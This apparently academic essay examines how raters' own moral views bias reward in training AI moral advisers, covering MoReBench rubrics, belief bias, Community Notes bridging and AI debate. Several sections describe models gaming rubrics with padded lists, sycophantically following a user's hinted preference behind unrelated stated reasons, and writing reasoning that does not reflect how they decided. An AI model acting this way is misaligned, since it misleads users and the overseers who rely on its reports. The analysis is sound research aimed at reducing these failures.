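Chiu and colleagues also compared the scores of 14 models with the priority each model gives to 16 values, and found no significant correlation. With so few models, only a strong correlation could have been significant. The two correlations closest to significance were for protection and freedom, which conflict in the care-home case. Models that gave less priority to protection and more to freedom tended to score higher. Chance could easily produce such a pattern among 16 values, but it is worth testing with more models.

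### How the rubric writer's views come in

The helpful and harmless dimensions together make up about 24% of the criteria, and a preferred verdict can still influence the score through them. The instructions allow a "helpful outcome" criterion to specify the answer the reasoning should reach, mainly when the AI system has to act or when all reasonable arguments lead to the same answer. People often disagree about whether the arguments do lead to the same answer. In an example about a parent who occasionally punishes a child, reviewers are asked to consider both sides but can decide whether to include a criterion against punishment in every case.

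Criteria about reasoning can also favour a verdict. Suppose the care-home rubric had a seventh criterion, worth +3, for recognising that a wish the mother expressed while well still matters. An answer can meet it and still conclude that her safety matters more, but answers that defend her refusal will mention the point more often. If 90% of them do, compared with 40% of the others, they score about 0.08 higher on average (0.5 × 3/19). An assistant can learn to earn those marks under either verdict by adding a sentence. If the criterion were instead "concludes that the son should respect her refusal", an assistant that put her safety first could earn the marks only by changing its verdict.

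*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that many of the human-written criteria in MoReBench reward one particular argument. The benchmark's instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet, and exclude those that belong to only one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios against this rule and propose new wording for those that broke it, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This changed the wording of 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

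Two examples come from a case about someone who hesitates to take medication that a therapist has recommended. One criterion gave credit for explaining that refusal would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward", and another for describing the bad precedent of ignoring a therapist's advice. Both are reasons to take the medication, so a thoughtful defence of refusing it that mentioned neither would lose marks. The revised criteria ask more broadly about the practical effects of refusal and the importance of the recommendation, and one also asks about the person's reasons for hesitating.

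The 44% figure depends on a strict judge. When Zhu and Lazar had three models check the criteria for 100 cases, all three agreed that the rule was broken by only 23.8% of the human-written criteria and 5.8% of the AI-written ones, though AI judges may prefer criteria worded as an AI would word them. Zhu and Lazar also didn't measure whether the faulty criteria tended to support particular verdicts, so their result shows that the rubrics rewarded certain arguments, but not how often this changed which conclusion scored best.

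Broader criteria can't favour a verdict if almost every answer meets them, but they are then less useful for training because they don't separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. In a closer look at five models, the three strongest met 58.5% of the rewritten criteria before the change and 96.3% after it, while two much smaller models went from 54.1% to 94.4%.

Having AI models write the rubrics would change whose views count. Zhu and Lazar compared human and AI rubrics for the same 100 cases. Of the criteria that appeared only in the human rubrics, 36% concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 15% of those that appeared only in the AI rubrics. The AI-only criteria put more emphasis on practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. An assistant trained on either rubric learns what the rubric's writer thinks a good moral argument should mention,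 so the writer's opinions affect the reward even though the rater's 0.7 may no longer do so.

A developer can at least make those opinions explicit. Chiu and colleagues wrote rubrics for another 150 examples, applying one of five named moral theories to each. Under their version of utilitarianism, the mother's refusal would matter only through its effects on people's welfare, while under their version of Kant's ethics, the answer would have to respect it as her choice. If an answer to the son scored well under one theory and badly under another, the developer would know which moral assumption the reward depended on. Someone would still have to choose the theories and decide how much each should count.

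### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Even with a neutral rubric, a rater who disagrees with an answer may judge its reasoning to be worse than it is. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they usually study it with short logical arguments. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* gives the example of arguing that all mammals are animals because all quadrupeds are mammals and all quadrupeds are animals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The same form of argument would lead to the false conclusion that all rectangles have equal sides, because all squares are rectangles and all squares have equal sides.

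In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted invalid arguments as valid about 90% of the time when they believed the conclusion, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. People also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Later studies also found this bias, but its size varies. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged 99% of arguments correctly when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they conflicted. *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* reports a much smaller difference, with 70% accuracy for believable material and 63% for unbelievable material.

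Researchers disagree about how to explain these errors. The usual view is that belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a challenge to this view, which is that people may distinguish them equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but be readier to say "valid" when they do. Either kind of error would give agreeing answers more reward. If raters are only readier to approve, a developer can measure how much higher they mark conclusions they share and subtract the difference, but if belief makes them worse at spotting errors, no later correction can recover what they missed.

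These experiments used arguments with a definite logical form, and participants knew to judge only whether the conclusion followed. A rater deciding whether an answer "explains why one consideration outweighs the other" has more room for interpretation, so the bias could well be larger. Replacing the rater with a language model may not help, since the first of these papers reports similar effects in such models.

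One reply is to break the judgment into small yes-or-no questions, as MoReBench does. A rater's preferred verdict is less likely to influence whether they think an answer mentions visiting carers than whether they find its whole argument convincing. Even small questions leave some discretion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where AI judges wrongly gave credit. In about a third of these errors, the judge accepted something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the rest, it accepted part of what a criterion required or a loosely related point. A judge who shares the answer's verdict might be more lenient about such gaps, though the study didn't test this. A developer could test it by reversing only the final verdict of a balanced discussion and checking whether the marks for identifying considerations change.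 The rater could also mark the reasoning before seeing the verdict.

### Length and lists

More than 91% of MoReBench's criteria have positive weights, and most of these reward an answer for including something, so the easiest way to gain marks is to include more. An answer could mention the son's guilt, his sister, the mother's neighbours, the cost of care and the views of her doctor without saying how any of them affects the decision.

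Training on medical and scientific rubrics has produced this behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong AI judge, then had other judges compare its answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and some of these could be met with a stock sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor.

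A long list can also make up for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes answers that fail to make the required decision and regain the lost points with material nobody asked for. In the care-home rubric, an answer that fails to weigh the mother's refusal against her safety loses only 3 of the 16 marks.

Chiu and colleagues offer a length-corrected score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. This correction favors short answers too strongly. Of the 14 models whose final answers they scored, Claude Sonnet 4 came last on the ordinary score with 63.4 and first on the corrected one with 30.6, because it wrote about 2,000 characters where the top scorer wrote about 6,000. If the formula were used to reward single answers, a curt 500-character reply that scored 30 would rank above a thorough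 2,000-character reply that scored 100.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that fixed templates earn marks less reliably. But if the full rubric favours certain arguments, a random part of it will favour them too, on average. A more direct way to discourage answers that only list considerations is to credit a consideration only when the answer says how it affects the verdict. For example, an answer that mentions neighbours would need to say something like "Her neighbours check on her every day, so a fall would not leave her alone for long." Raters would then need to judge whether the connection makes sense, so belief bias could affect their scores more.

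### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

Process scoring assumes that the reasons in an answer are related to how the assistant reached its verdict. Suppose the son's message hints that he has already decided on the move, and the hint tips the assistant towards "permissible". If the assistant then writes a careful argument that never mentions the hint, the answer can earn full marks even though it is sycophantic.

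*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises this concern about moral justifications in general, which may be fluent but have no causal connection to the model's output. It cites evidence that even models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often write reasoning that does not reflect how they reached their answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), explicit deliberation did little to make models' moral verdicts more stable.

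Chiu and colleagues found contrary evidence when they replaced the reasoning that three models had written for themselves with an expert's argument for the opposite action. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert's argument supported a model's original choice, the model changed it in fewer than 10% of cases. The reasoning text can therefore strongly affect the verdict. But the experts' arguments ended with a clear recommendation, which the models may simply have followed. The experiment also doesn't show that a model's own reasoning mentions everything that influenced its choice.

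If the process score were the only reward, the assistant would gain nothing by following the son's hint. But developers usually combine several rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. When answers for both verdicts earn 1.0 for their reasoning, a second reward of just 0.05 for pleasing the user gives the answer the user prefers a higher total.

A developer can test whether the assistant's stated reasons produced its answer by changing the message. If the son leans towards the move in one version and against it in another, with the same facts, the verdict should stay the same. If the assistant says the decision depends on whether the mother understands her situation, changing that fact should change the verdict, or at least make the assistant less confident. If the verdict changes with the son's leaning but not with that fact, the stated reasons did not produce it. These checks require several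 answers to each question, and they detect only influences that somebody thought to vary.

### The well-argued bad conclusion

If the verdict doesn't count, an answer with a terrible verdict can still score well. In one MoReBench scenario, a climber called Alex shows signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition. The rubric has 20 criteria with weights that add up to 51, and it gives −3 to an answer that recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague. An answer that did so but met every other requirement would score 48/51, or 94%. In the care-home rubric, an otherwise perfect answer that told the son to trick his mother into moving would score 13/16, the same as the "wrong to override" answer, whose only fault was failing to consider whether she could still understand the decision.

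The obvious remedy is a veto, which gives an answer zero if it meets a serious harm criterion, however good the rest of it is. This stops good marks elsewhere from offsetting harmful advice, but only for harms that the rubric's author has listed. Adding a veto also means taking a moral position. Few people would object to a veto on abandoning a sick climber, but a rubric author who thinks it is seriously wrong to override any competent refusal could veto the verdict "permissible" on the same grounds. Answers that reached that verdict would then earn nothing, however well reasoned, because the rubric's author disagreed with it.

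People often recognise a bad conclusion before they can explain what is wrong with the argument. Most would reject the claim that a surgeon may kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, yet philosophers still disagree about which premise fails. So even if good reasoning does not lead to monstrous conclusions, as a defender of process scoring can argue, a careful rater may not find the flaw. A rater barred from considering the conclusion also has to ignore their reaction to it, which is evidence that a flaw exists. But strong reactions can be mistaken too, as when many people thought it outrageous that women should vote.

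One compromise is to let a shocking conclusion trigger a second review but not lower the score by itself. The reviewers recheck the facts, the inferences and what the answer left out, and take off marks only for a fault they can name. If they rechecked only answers whose conclusions they disliked, they would find more faults in those answers by looking harder, and agreement would again earn more reward. The developer would therefore also have to send them an equal number of answers whose conclusions they welcome.

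## Choosing raters who reflect or who disagree with one another

A rater's stance can affect the marks even when the rubric favours no verdict, so a developer can also change who the raters are and the conditions they work in. One approach uses people who have thought carefully about a case, in the hope that their marks depend less on a first reaction. Another requires approval from people who disagree with each other, so that pleasing one side is not enough.

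### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, described who could make considered judgments and under what conditions. He wanted a way to justify moral principles, and proposed to begin with the verdicts of people who were likely to judge well. His competent judge has four characteristics:

- normal intelligence, which need not be exceptional;
- knowledge of how the world ordinarily works and of the facts of the case;
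- reasonableness, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and trying to allow for one's own prejudices;
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or by imagining each of them as one's own.

Rawls's list of qualifications for judges does not mention the verdicts they reach. He wanted to use those verdicts as evidence for principles, which would be circular if he had chosen the judges because they accepted those principles. A developer who screened raters by their verdicts on a few test cases would have the same problem.

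A competent judge's verdict counts as considered only if it meets further conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, look into the facts, and let everyone concerned state their side. The case must be a real conflict, preferably of a familiar kind. The judge must feel certain of the verdict and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical theory. Competent judges must also give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.

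That last condition is a serious obstacle for a developer. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls says that none of their judgments counts as a considered judgment. The care-home question might well divide people like this, and a rater who puts "wrong" at 0.7 doesn't feel certain either. A developer who applied Rawls's conditions strictly would discard ratings on the contested questions where a rater's stance matters most. To train on those questions, the developer has to stop requiring certainty and agreement, but can still require each rater's judgment to be stable.

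### A protocol for reflective rating

The remaining conditions suggest a procedure for the son's question.

1. The developer excludes raters with a stake in the answer, such as employees of care-home companies, and pays the others the same whatever they decide.
2. Each rater reads the facts, together with a statement of the mother's side as well as the son's.
3. The rater compares two answers, one for each verdict, and records a first choice.
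4. Two days later the rater writes down the best reason for each verdict, imagining the decision first as the mother and then as the son.
5. The rater chooses again, with the answers in the opposite order. Only this second choice enters the training data.

In this procedure, the reflective rater judges the answers directly, unlike in scoring by later endorsement. A well-reasoned answer can therefore earn reward even from a rater who disagrees with it.

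The developer can measure whether reflection helped by comparing raters' choices before and after it. Suppose the two answers are equally good and raters pick the one that matches their stance 60% of the time at first but 52% of the time after reflection. The reward advantage for agreement then falls from 0.41 to 0.08. If raters still pick the matching answer 60% of the time after reflection, the extra work has not reduced that advantage.

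### Order and wording effects in professional philosophers

Moral philosophers are obvious candidates to be raters, as they were to write MoReBench's rubrics. According to what philosophers call the expertise defence, training in ethics protects people from irrelevant influences. If so, changing the order or wording of cases should affect philosophers' judgements less than other people's.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups, using pairs of cases that philosophers often discuss. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people condemn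 pushing the man. Those who read Push first tend to condemn flipping the switch too, but those who read Switch first often accept flipping it and still condemn the push. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other two groups.

The order of the cases also affected which principles they accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Schwitzgebel's (2012) blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a PhD in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel's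 simplest interpretation is that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill at finding principles to justify a judgment after the fact. If so, the written reasons in step 4 could make a first reaction look better supported without correcting it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tried to remove the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

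The order effect remained. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch at 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases as equally bad or good when they read Switch first, compared with 56% when they read it second.

The effect of wording was even larger. Participants imagined a disaster that would kill hundreds of people and chose between a safe programme, which would certainly save some of them, and a risky one, which might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options described how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the same options described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

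Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had already had a stable opinion, showed no smaller effects. The instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effects either, though they roughly doubled the median time on the first boxcar case, from 49 to 98 seconds. They did lower the share of participants who treated the two boxcar cases as equivalent, from 54% to 39%. But a minute and a half without new information is a weak version of reflection, so the result is little evidence of how two days and the mother's medical notes would affect judgments.

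The finding about principles was less robust. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Replies in defence of expertise

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the results of the 2012 study odd. Philosophers have taught and written about these cases for years, so, expert or not, they should have reported the opinion they already held, whatever the order of presentation. Rini argues that those who shifted were probably giving fleeting or uncertain reactions, which Rawls would not have counted as considered judgments. They were also a minority, since order changed the endorsement of double effect for an estimated 34% of the ethics specialists. Expertise might also consist in recognising unreliable intuitions and setting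 them aside, rather than in having better intuitions.

The later experiment weakens this defence, because philosophers who called their opinions stable shifted as much as the rest. But people may misjudge how stable their opinions are, and the subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a limited advantage for experts. They tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five he would save or the one he would kill. The change in wording significantly affected laypeople's judgments but not philosophers'. In the disaster problem, describing outcomes in terms of people saved or people dying changed both groups' judgments. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat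 smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wiegmann has acknowledged that laypeople's result on the shark case would lose significance after a correction for testing several effects.

A philosophy degree is therefore a poor criterion for selecting consistent raters. The developer can test consistency directly by giving candidates the same case again weeks later, with the order and wording changed, and keeping those whose verdicts stay the same. These raters would add less noise to the reward, though they could still be consistently wrong.

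### When people rate a model above an ethicist

The choice of rater matters less if raters can recognise good moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) seems to bear on this. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They judged GPT-4o's advice to be more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly.

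These ratings can show which advice people preferred but not which was better, because there is no answer key and the only standard is the raters' own moral views. In the first of the paper's two studies, which compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary people, raters also agreed with the model's assessments more often than with the humans'. Agreement and high marks went together, which would happen whether the model reasoned better or had learned what most people think. GPT-4o had also learned from human ratings, so high marks from people were to be expected.

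Writing style further complicates the comparison. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and rated GPT-4's higher than those written by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the difference to style and notes that undergraduates wrote the human answers. Researchers can reduce this problem, as they did in the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that its advice would read like his. Matching the style still doesn't control for whether raters agree with the advice. To do that, researchers would need to record each rater's verdict on a dilemma before showing them any advice, then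 compare the marks from raters who agreed with the advice and raters who didn't.

### What structured deliberation does to opinions

Discussing a stance with other people may test it harder than reflecting on it alone. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts from competing sides and answer the same survey again.

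In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at one such event, America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found large shifts towards the other party's position that did not appear in a control group. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

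Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. Defenders of deliberative polling reply that mixed groups, moderators and briefing papers prevent this. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls and found that they were neither routine nor strong.

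Critics also object that the organisers decide what the briefing papers contain and which experts attend, so a change of opinion may partly reflect those choices. People who will give up a weekend to discuss policy may be unusually open to persuasion. These studies can show what people thought after hearing more, but not that their later opinions were better.

### How reflection changes the incentive

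In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, if reflection weakens the rater's prior θ from 0.7 to 0.6, the ordinary adviser's misreporting falls from 21% to 9%. If the rater instead finds good arguments for their first view and moves to 0.75, misreporting rises to 29%. If the rater changes sides, from 0.7 to 0.3, misreporting stays at 21% but now favours "permissible". Reflection therefore reduces the incentive to agree only when it leaves raters less certain, and a sound argument may rightly make them more certain.

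Reflection can also help without changing the rater's prior view, if the rater learns to spot bad inferences in answers they agree with. The assistant would then lose reward for the flaw even when the rater liked its conclusion. The philosophers' results give little reason to assume that raters who reflect learn this automatically.

An assistant can still earn reward by learning what reflective people tend to conclude. MedEthEx, an early medical ethics system, is a simple example. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how an ethicist trained it by judging scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment. The system learned a rule that reproduced the ethicist's verdicts, and it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. A modern assistant trained on a panel of thoughtful raters would also learn the panel's verdicts, but less obviously.

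### Requiring approval from opposed raters

Bridging uses disagreement between raters instead of trying to resolve it. Its best-known application is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm behind it.

1. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
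2. The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

   predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

   where μ is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two positions lie on a single scale, and a note gains if its position has the same sign as the rater's.
3. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on positions, so the algorithm explains a rating by shared position where it can.
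4. X shows the note to everyone if its intercept, the part of its appeal that shared position can't explain, reaches about 0.40. The company has added further rules over time.

Nobody tells the algorithm who is liberal or conservative. It infers positions from who rates which notes alike.

A developer could use the intercept as an answer's reward. Suppose 90 raters think the mother's consent should come first (position +1) and 10 think her safety should (position −1). All the raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.5. The table gives each group's average rating for four answers, ignoring the penalty.

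| Answer | Consent first (90) | Safety first (10) | Plain average | Position | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", one-sided | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| "Permissible", one-sided | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| "Wrong", takes the risk of falls seriously | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Ask her doctor and talk as a family" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

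For the one-sided "wrong" answer, the halfway point between the two groups is 0.5, which is no better than the baseline, so its intercept is zero. A plain average would have scored it 0.64 higher than the one-sided "permissible" answer, only because more raters shared its view.

The example assumes the midpoint between the groups is known, but the real algorithm has to find it. The penalty favours rater positions that average near zero, so a pool with nine people on one side for every one on the other can pull the midpoint towards the majority. Recruiting equal numbers from each side avoids this.

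In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, reporting "wrong" instead of "permissible" raises an adviser's reputation by 0.089 with a rater whose prior for "wrong" is 0.7, and lowers it by the same amount with one whose prior is 0.3. If both raters count equally, the adviser gains nothing by slanting its report. Raters with priors of 0.8 and 0.6 both lean toward "wrong", though they may see themselves as opponents, so reporting "wrong" gains the adviser 0.156 with the first and 0.041 with the second. Bridging therefore cancels the reward for agreement only when the raters' priors are on opposite sides of 0.5.

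### Bland answers and shared views

In the table, the advice to ask a doctor and talk as a family earns the highest intercept, although it hardly answers the son's question. Any definite verdict will displease somebody, so an assistant can raise its reward by avoiding one. A developer can reduce this incentive by comparing only answers that reach the same verdict. Among answers that say "wrong", the one that takes the risk of falls seriously has an intercept of 0.20, and the one-sided version has 0.00. Bridging then rewards the assistant for stating its case in a way that opponents can respect, but some other part of the reward has to determine which verdict is favoured.

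Community Notes shows a strength and a weakness of requiring opposed raters to agree. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97.5% of them accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never reach the public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which contributors had written accurate notes, and found that X had not shown those notes to all users on 209 of the posts. Opposed raters often fail to agree on the most divisive subjects, even when a note is correct. Evidence can help them agree on factual questions, but it may not help if they disagree about consent.

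AI systems can also learn to write for this kind of approval. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft many notes from existing ones, then picked the drafts that a simulated panel of varied raters was likely to find helpful. People preferred the chosen drafts to the best existing notes about three quarters of the time. The method wins broad approval, and an AI moral adviser trained this way would look for whatever opposed raters have in common.

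Raters who disagree on one question may share a mistaken belief about another. For example, raters who disagree about consent may all believe that a good son should ignore his own exhaustion. Both groups would then mark down an answer telling him that his health matters too, and bridging would treat their low ratings as a sign of poor quality. The algorithm also finds only the division that best explains the ratings. If that division is party politics, raters from opposite parties could share a view about ageing parents, and an AI system would still earn reward for agreeing with it.

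### Errors shared by raters who work under the same conditions

Raters can also share an error because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This remains a hypothesis, because the evidence for such strain comes mainly from content moderation and nobody has measured its effect on the ratings used in training.

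Even a small effect would matter. Suppose raters normally choose the comforting answer half the time, but a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raters overall then choose it 53% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. At an optimisation pressure of β = 5, a model that began by producing comforting and challenging answers equally often would produce comforting ones 65% of the time. At β = 10, it would do so 77% of the time.

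The usual quality check, whether raters agree with each other, would miss this. Two independent raters who each choose the comforting answer 53% of the time agree on 50.2% of comparisons, up from 50%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the distorted preference. Even that gain may be small if people who work together make related errors. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

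Bridging would not help either. If consent-first and safety-first raters work the same shifts for the same contractor, strain could push both groups towards the comforting answer. The algorithm would then raise that answer's intercept because raters with opposed positions liked it. Recruiting opposed raters from different employers and countries would make this less likely.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change across many raters at once when their working conditions change. A developer could also assign conditions at random, giving the same pairs of answers to some raters at the start of a shift and to others after hours of distressing conversations. This would measure how much the work itself changes their choices, but it would not detect a moral mistake that raters make in both conditions.

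## Having AI debaters argue both sides before the rater

Raters who reflect alone, or who all share the same mistaken belief, may never encounter a good argument against what they believe. A debate presents them with one by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers. The rater, whom researchers call the judge, decides which system wins.

### The debate game

The method comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and has five steps.

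1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win more often.

The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards the assistant can simply give its answer.

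The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which no judge could count. The debater must also say how many of them are below half a billion, and the opponent then points to the half where the count is wrong. They keep halving the range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A debater who gives a false total therefore loses to a capable opponent.

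Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

A debate about the mother can narrow in the same way. One debater says she is in grave danger at home, the other replies that carers could visit, and the first answers that none are available at night, which the judge can check. But another line of argument may end with the claim that danger this grave justifies overruling her. The judge can check that claim only against their own view, which is how the rater's stance originally influenced the evaluation.

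### Why developers assign the sides

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If the judge has a stance, this freedom can again reward debaters for agreeing with the judge. Suppose two equally skilled debaters face a judge who initially gives "wrong to override" a probability of 0.7, and that "wrong" wins 70% of debates against "permissible". If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time. The table shows how often a debater wins.

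| | Opponent says "wrong" | Opponent says "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Debater says "wrong" | 50% | 70% |
| Debater says "permissible" | 30% | 50% |

A debater does better by saying "wrong" whatever the opponent does, so both debaters will learn to say it, and the judge will never hear the case for "permissible".

Most later experiments assign the sides instead. A debater that has to defend each answer half the time can't simply adopt the judge's view, so it can win more often only by making a better case for its assigned side.

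The judge may still rule for the side they already favored. If "wrong" wins 70% of debates and the developer uses the verdicts to train the assistant that answers the son, "wrong" earns 0.85 more reward than "permissible" under the Bradley–Terry formula. Debate reduces this advantage only if the arguments change judges' minds. A judge who starts out 70% confident in "wrong" and follows Bayes' theorem will switch only if the arguments are more than 2.33 (0.7/0.3) times as likely to come up when "permissible" is right as when it is wrong. For a judge who starts at 90%, the ratio must exceed 9.

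Assigning sides also rules out answers that take neither side. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to win by admitting that a question is too hard to settle and defending that admission. The best answer to the son may be that it depends on whether his mother understands the danger, but a debater who must argue for "wrong" or "permissible" can't give it.

### Competition as a check on slanted reports

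Gentzkow and Shapiro give a reason to expect that an opponent would help, because in their model of reputation a competitor can bring the truth out. One newspaper gets a story first. Its rivals then learn the truth and publish their own reports, and a reader sees at least one of these with probability φ. If the truth would have emerged anyway with probability m, the reader's total chance of learning it is

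μ = m + (1 − m) × φ

In the earlier example, an adviser with no leaning of its own reported honestly once μ reached about 0.21. If m is 0.05, rivals need to reach the reader only 17% of the time for the adviser to report honestly.

In this model, if one company owns all the newspapers and they share a reputation, each confirms what the first one reported, so adding more newspapers has no effect. Two debaters are often copies of the same AI model, but because one can win only if the other loses, neither gains by covering for the other.

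Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a rival who wants only to damage another's reputation has a motive to lie when readers cannot verify its report. When it must supply evidence that readers can verify, the same motive makes it work harder to expose errors. A debater rewarded only for winning is such a rival. It should be useful in a dispute about how often people like the mother fall, because the judge can check the figures, and less useful in one about how much her consent should count.

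The model also requires some chance, however small, that readers will discover the truth without the newspapers' help. Without that chance, honest reporting by rivals is only one of several stable outcomes. In another, an ordinary newspaper's report is unrelated to the facts.

Competition can even strengthen the bias toward confirming what the audience already believes, as Panova (2026) shows in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*. In this model, readers decide after a first round of news which outlets to read next. If two outlets contradict each other and the truth stays hidden, readers keep the one that confirmed their prior and drop the other. Unlike a lone outlet, each therefore risks looking less competent than its rival.

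If a strong outlet is always right and a weak one is right 75% of the time, Panova's formulas give these results for two strengths of prior.

| Readers' prior | A lone outlet reports honestly if the truth comes out | Two rivals report honestly if the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | at any rate, even never | at least 45% of the time |
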